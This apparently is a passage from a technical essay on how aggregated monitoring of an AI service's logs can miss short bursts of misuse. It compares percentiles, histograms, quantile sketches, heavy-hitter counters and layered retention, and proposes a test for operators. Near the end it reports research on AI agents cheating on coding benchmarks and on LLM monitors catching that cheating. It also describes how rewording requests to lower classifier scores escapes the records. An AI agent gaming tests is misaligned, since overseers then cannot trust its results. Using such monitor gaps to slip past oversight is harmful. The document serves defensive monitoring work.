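Guo tested both versions on nine years of data from a windy site in Texas, using the 1,489 days when the wind was strong enough to move soil. He compared the erosive power of each day's rebuilt winds with that of the measured ones, using the Nash-Sutcliffe coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a method no better than guessing the overall average every day. The coefficient was 0.81 with the daily mean alone and 0.92 with the daily maximum as well, so one extra number a day removed more than half of the remaining squared error. The highest daily erosive power was 13% too high without the maximum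 and 2% too high with it.

The method assumes that the wind rises and falls smoothly once a day, and Guo warns that the fractions in the formulas may not suit other regions. The method would work badly on the earlier example of a 20-minute gale. If the gale fell within one clock hour, that hour would average 11.7 m/s and every other hour would average 5 m/s. The formula would give nine hours above 7 m/s instead of one.

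Severe misuse has no typical daily shape to assume, so nobody could rebuild the burst from a mean and a maximum in this way.

### Why stored percentiles mislead

The 99th percentile of a day's scores is the score that 99% of exchanges do not exceed. Averaging the 24 hourly percentiles does not give the daily percentile. Suppose every hour has the same number of exchanges, and in six of those hours 5% of exchanges score 0.8, while all other exchanges that day score 0.1. The hourly 99th percentile is 0.8 in those six hours and 0.1 in the other 18, for an average of 0.275. But 1.25% of the day's exchanges score 0.8, so the daily 99th percentile is 0.8. If the high scores last only three hours, they make up 0.625% of the day's exchanges. The average is then 0.19, and the daily 99th percentile is 0.1.

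The error can therefore go in either direction, and the stored percentiles are not enough to correct it. *Histograms and summaries*, a guide from the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus, calls such averages "statistically nonsensical".

A correctly computed percentile can still miss the burst. The 99.9th percentile has 10,000 of the day's 10 million exchanges above it, so 40 more high scores hardly move it. The 99.999th has 100 above it, and only 64 exchanges score above 0.9 on the day of the burst, so it stays below 0.9. The 99.9995th, with 50 exchanges above it, would rise from below 0.9 on a normal day to above 0.9. But if traffic and ordinary high scores both doubled, it would stay below 0.9 despite the burst.

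### Histograms and quantile sketches

A histogram avoids the problem with averaging because it stores how many values fall into each of several ranges, called buckets. Hourly histograms with the same buckets add up exactly, and an analyst can estimate any percentile from the total. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the width of the buckets. In an example from Prometheus, nearly all requests take 220 milliseconds, and the estimated 95th percentile is 295 milliseconds with a bucket from 200 to 300 but 228 with a bucket from 210 to 229.

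The top bucket matters most for detecting the burst. If it covered all scores from 0.5 to 1 and usually held 2,500 exchanges a day, the burst would raise its count by only 0.8 standard deviations. The service should also choose its bucket boundaries carefully at the start, since combining histograms with different custom boundaries can put everything in a single bucket.

Quantile sketches choose the ranges automatically. *DDSketch* (Masson, Rim and Lee, 2019) describes one that the monitoring company Datadog uses. Each bucket's upper boundary is a fixed percentage above its lower one, about 2% for estimates within 1% of the true value. Merging two sketches means adding the counts in matching buckets. If the number of buckets reaches a set limit, the sketch combines the lowest ones, so the high values keep their detail.

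Covering scores from 0.0001 to 1 takes about 460 buckets, or 3.7 kilobytes at eight bytes each. The burst adds 40 exchanges to the bucket from 0.942 to 0.961, which would otherwise gain about one every five hours. The burst is therefore obvious in the bucket counts, although the 99.9th percentile calculated from those counts barely changes. For detecting such a burst, the number of scores above 0.94 is more useful to an analyst than the score at a given percentile.

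One drawback is that scores of 0.981 and 0.9999 share a bucket. A service could separate them by recording 1 minus the score, which makes the buckets narrowest for the highest scores. It would then need to allow plenty of buckets, because the sketch combines the lowest ones first, and those would hold the most severe exchanges.

The t-digest, another popular sketch, sorts values into clusters and stores the mean and size of each. Dunning and Ertl (2019), in *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests*, keep the clusters small at both ends of the distribution and let them grow in the middle. One common rule limits their size with the function

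k(q) = (δ/2π) × arcsin(2q − 1)

Here q is the share of values below a given point, and δ roughly sets the number of clusters. A cluster of more than one value can span at most one unit of k. With δ at 100, the top cluster can therefore contain sin²(π/100), or about 0.1%, of all values, which is nearly 9,900 exchanges on the example day. The 40 severe exchanges could share a cluster with thousands of others, and the digest would store only the cluster's average. Even with δ at 1,000, the top cluster could hold nearly 100 exchanges.

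*Theory meets Practice at the Median* (Cormode, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) also lists logarithmic rules, which suit rare events better because they shrink the clusters at the ends to single values. The paper shows that a t-digest's error can be almost unlimited on data that range from extremely small to extremely large numbers. Scores rounded to a few decimals do not span such a range. On ordinary data, the t-digest was more accurate than ReqSketch, an alternative with a guaranteed error limit. Hourly t-digests can be merged into a daily one, but Dunning and Ertl acknowledge that the error after merging is hard to bound.

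Many sketches guarantee only that the error in an exchange's rank stays within a fixed share of the whole log. If that share is 1%, a rank in a log of 10 million exchanges could be off by 100,000 places. *SplineSketch* (Łukasiewicz, Tětek and Veselý, 2025) reports errors 2 to 20 times smaller than the t-digest's, and typically 10 to 200 times smaller than the number of values divided by the number of buckets. With 200 buckets, the error on the example day would typically be 250 to 5,000 places, which is still larger than the burst of 40.

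ReqSketch instead limits the error to a percentage of the rank, and a service can count ranks from the top. A 1% error at rank 64 is then less than one place. The open-source library Apache DataSketches recommends this type of sketch for ranks such as the 99.999th percentile. Domes and Veselý (2026), in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, designed a version that needs less space in theory and keeps its guarantee however many times a service merges the sketches. In early tests that merged sketches of similar size, this version had about half ReqSketch's error.

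### Lists of accounts

None of these summaries of scores shows that one account sent all 40 exchanges. A list of the accounts with the most flags does, but merging hourly lists can produce the wrong list for the day. Suppose that a new set of ten accounts gets five flags each every hour, while one other account gets four flags every hour. That account never appears in an hourly top ten, although its 96 flags are by far the highest total for the day.

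The Misra-Gries algorithm (1982) avoids this with a fixed number of counters. Each flag adds one to its account's counter. If the account has no counter and none is free, the algorithm subtracts one from every counter and frees those that reach zero. With k counters and N flags, it underestimates an account's total by at most N/(k + 1). *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (Anderson, Bevin et al., 2017) describes a version that merges summaries faster and lets each event add any positive weight, such as a severity score.

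The choice of what to count matters more than the choice of algorithm. The version in Apache DataSketches uses 18 bytes per slot, or 37 kilobytes for 2,048 slots. If the service counted all 10 million exchanges, an account's total could be uncertain by up to 17,090. If it counted only the 64 high-scoring exchanges, the totals would be exact, because the algorithm keeps exact totals for up to about 1,500 different accounts. If it counted the noisier classifier's 2,440 flags, the uncertainty would be at most about four, so an account with a total of 40 would still stand out.

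Adding up the scores of all exchanges would work badly because the burst contributes only 38 points to a daily total of about 200,000, and the uncertainty in that total could reach 340 points.

### Keeping different records for different lengths of time

Even the best summary cannot show what a user asked for. A service can keep the text most likely to matter by storing its records in layers. It would keep flagged conversations in full, along with a random sample of the rest. It would keep each account's flags for longer than the conversations, and aggregates indefinitely.

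We can estimate the storage by assuming that each of the example's million daily conversations has ten exchanges, and that each exchange takes 11 kilobytes uncompressed. The 11 kilobytes is based on Zhong and colleagues' finding that an AI agent's action and its result averaged about 11,000 characters on one coding test. The noisier classifier flags 2,400 harmless conversations a day, and the burst adds four more flagged conversations.

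| Layer | Size per day | Kept for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a flag | 264 MB | 2 years | 193 GB |
| Flags per account, at 32 bytes each | 77 KB | 5 years | 140 MB |
| Random 0.1% of conversations | 110 MB | 1 year | 40 GB |
| Hourly sketches of all scores | 88 KB | Indefinitely | 32 MB a year |

The layers total about 233 gigabytes, compared with 80 terabytes for two years of the full log. The stronger argument for them is probably privacy, because they contain the text of only about 0.34% of conversations. Thirty days of the full log would take up only 3.3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, so privacy is a greater obstacle than cost for a service of this size. The service would still need to keep the full log for a short time so that it can save the earlier messages when a conversation is flagged late. Legal limits could also shorten some of the retention periods.

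The design's weakness is that three of its four layers depend on the same classifier. If the user words the requests so that all 40 score 0.3, the service deletes the conversations on schedule and records no flags for the account. The hourly sketch gains 40 entries around 0.3, among many ordinary ones. Only the random sample could still contain the text, and it has a 99.6% chance of missing all four conversations.

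Running the latest classifier over the whole log shortly before deletion would help with harms that somebody recognises within the month. The sample is useful for harms recognised later if they are widespread. If a harm occurs in eight unrelated conversations a day, a year's sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of those conversations.

### Searching for harms that nobody has defined

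Someone has to read the sample to notice a harm that no one has defined, and reading 1,000 conversations a day is slow. Hodoscope, a tool Zhong and colleagues used to compare AI agents' actions across models, can help reviewers choose what to read first. It maps the actions in two dimensions, highlights clusters that are unusually common in one group, and suggests a reading order that favours those clusters but avoids near-duplicates.

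Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. With Hodoscope, it took one action on Commit0, compared with six in random order, and three on SWE-bench, compared with 29. The reduction was largest on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, where it took four actions instead of 91. Across the three benchmarks, Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23.

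These cases were far more common than severe misuse in a usage log. Cheating made up 17% of the relevant model's actions on Commit0 and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench, whereas the burst is four exchanges in a million. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The tool works best with a comparison group. Without one, finding the first case on ImpossibleBench took 62 actions instead of four. A service could perhaps compare this month's sample with last month's, but a harm equally common in both would not stand out.

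Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that rate, the 10,000 exchanges in the daily sample would cost about $30 and the entire example log about $30,000 a day. Cheaper models found the first cases about as quickly, so the cost could be much lower.

A reviewer who finds a new kind of misuse can describe it to the automated monitors, but this does not always improve them. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the monitors' instructions. At a 5% false alarm rate, this raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's share from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks. A service should therefore test a revised monitor on old cases before relying on it.

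### A test that operators can run

An operator can find out what its summaries lose by repeating the wind comparison on its own logs. It would choose a period for which it still has the raw entries, such as the past 30 days, and list the known incidents. It would then add artificial incidents that vary in length, number of exchanges and number of accounts. It should insert these as text before the classifier scores anything, because inserting high scores directly would give valid results only if the classifier never missed an incident.

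The operator would then compute each summary with bins of 20 minutes, an hour, a day and a month, and set alarm limits so that each has the same false alarm rate. For every incident, it would record whether the summary raised an alarm, how long after the first harmful exchange the alarm came, and whether an investigator could still identify the account.

The results would show how large an incident has to be before each summary reveals it. The table gives calculated values for the noisier classifier, with about one false alarm a year for each summary. These values apply if the classifier flags every harmful exchange and the whole incident comes from one account and falls within one bin.

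| Summary | Smallest incident found nine times in ten | Longest wait for the bin to end |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute count | 33 flags | 20 minutes |
| Hourly count | 53 flags | 1 hour |
| Daily count | About 200 flags | 1 day |
| 30-day count | About 750 flags | 30 days |
| Daily flags per account | 3 flags | 1 day |

By this standard, only the 20-minute count and the flags per account would reliably reveal the burst of 40 exchanges. If each exchange had come from a different account, only the 20-minute count would reliably reveal the burst.

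A real log would give less tidy results because false flags cluster and traffic varies over the day, which is a good reason to run the test on real data. A month is too short to check a limit meant to give one false alarm a year, so the operator would need to accept more frequent alarms during the test or set the limits from older flag counts.

Known incidents make the test too easy because the operator knows about many of them only through its own monitoring. Incidents that outsiders reported, or that investigators found long after the event, are more informative. The operator should also repeat the test using only the records that would remain after 60 days or a year. By then, the stored counts might still show an alarm when the text needed to explain it is gone.

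A company could publish the results without revealing anything about its users if it left out the details of real incidents. It might prefer to keep the exact alarm limits secret.
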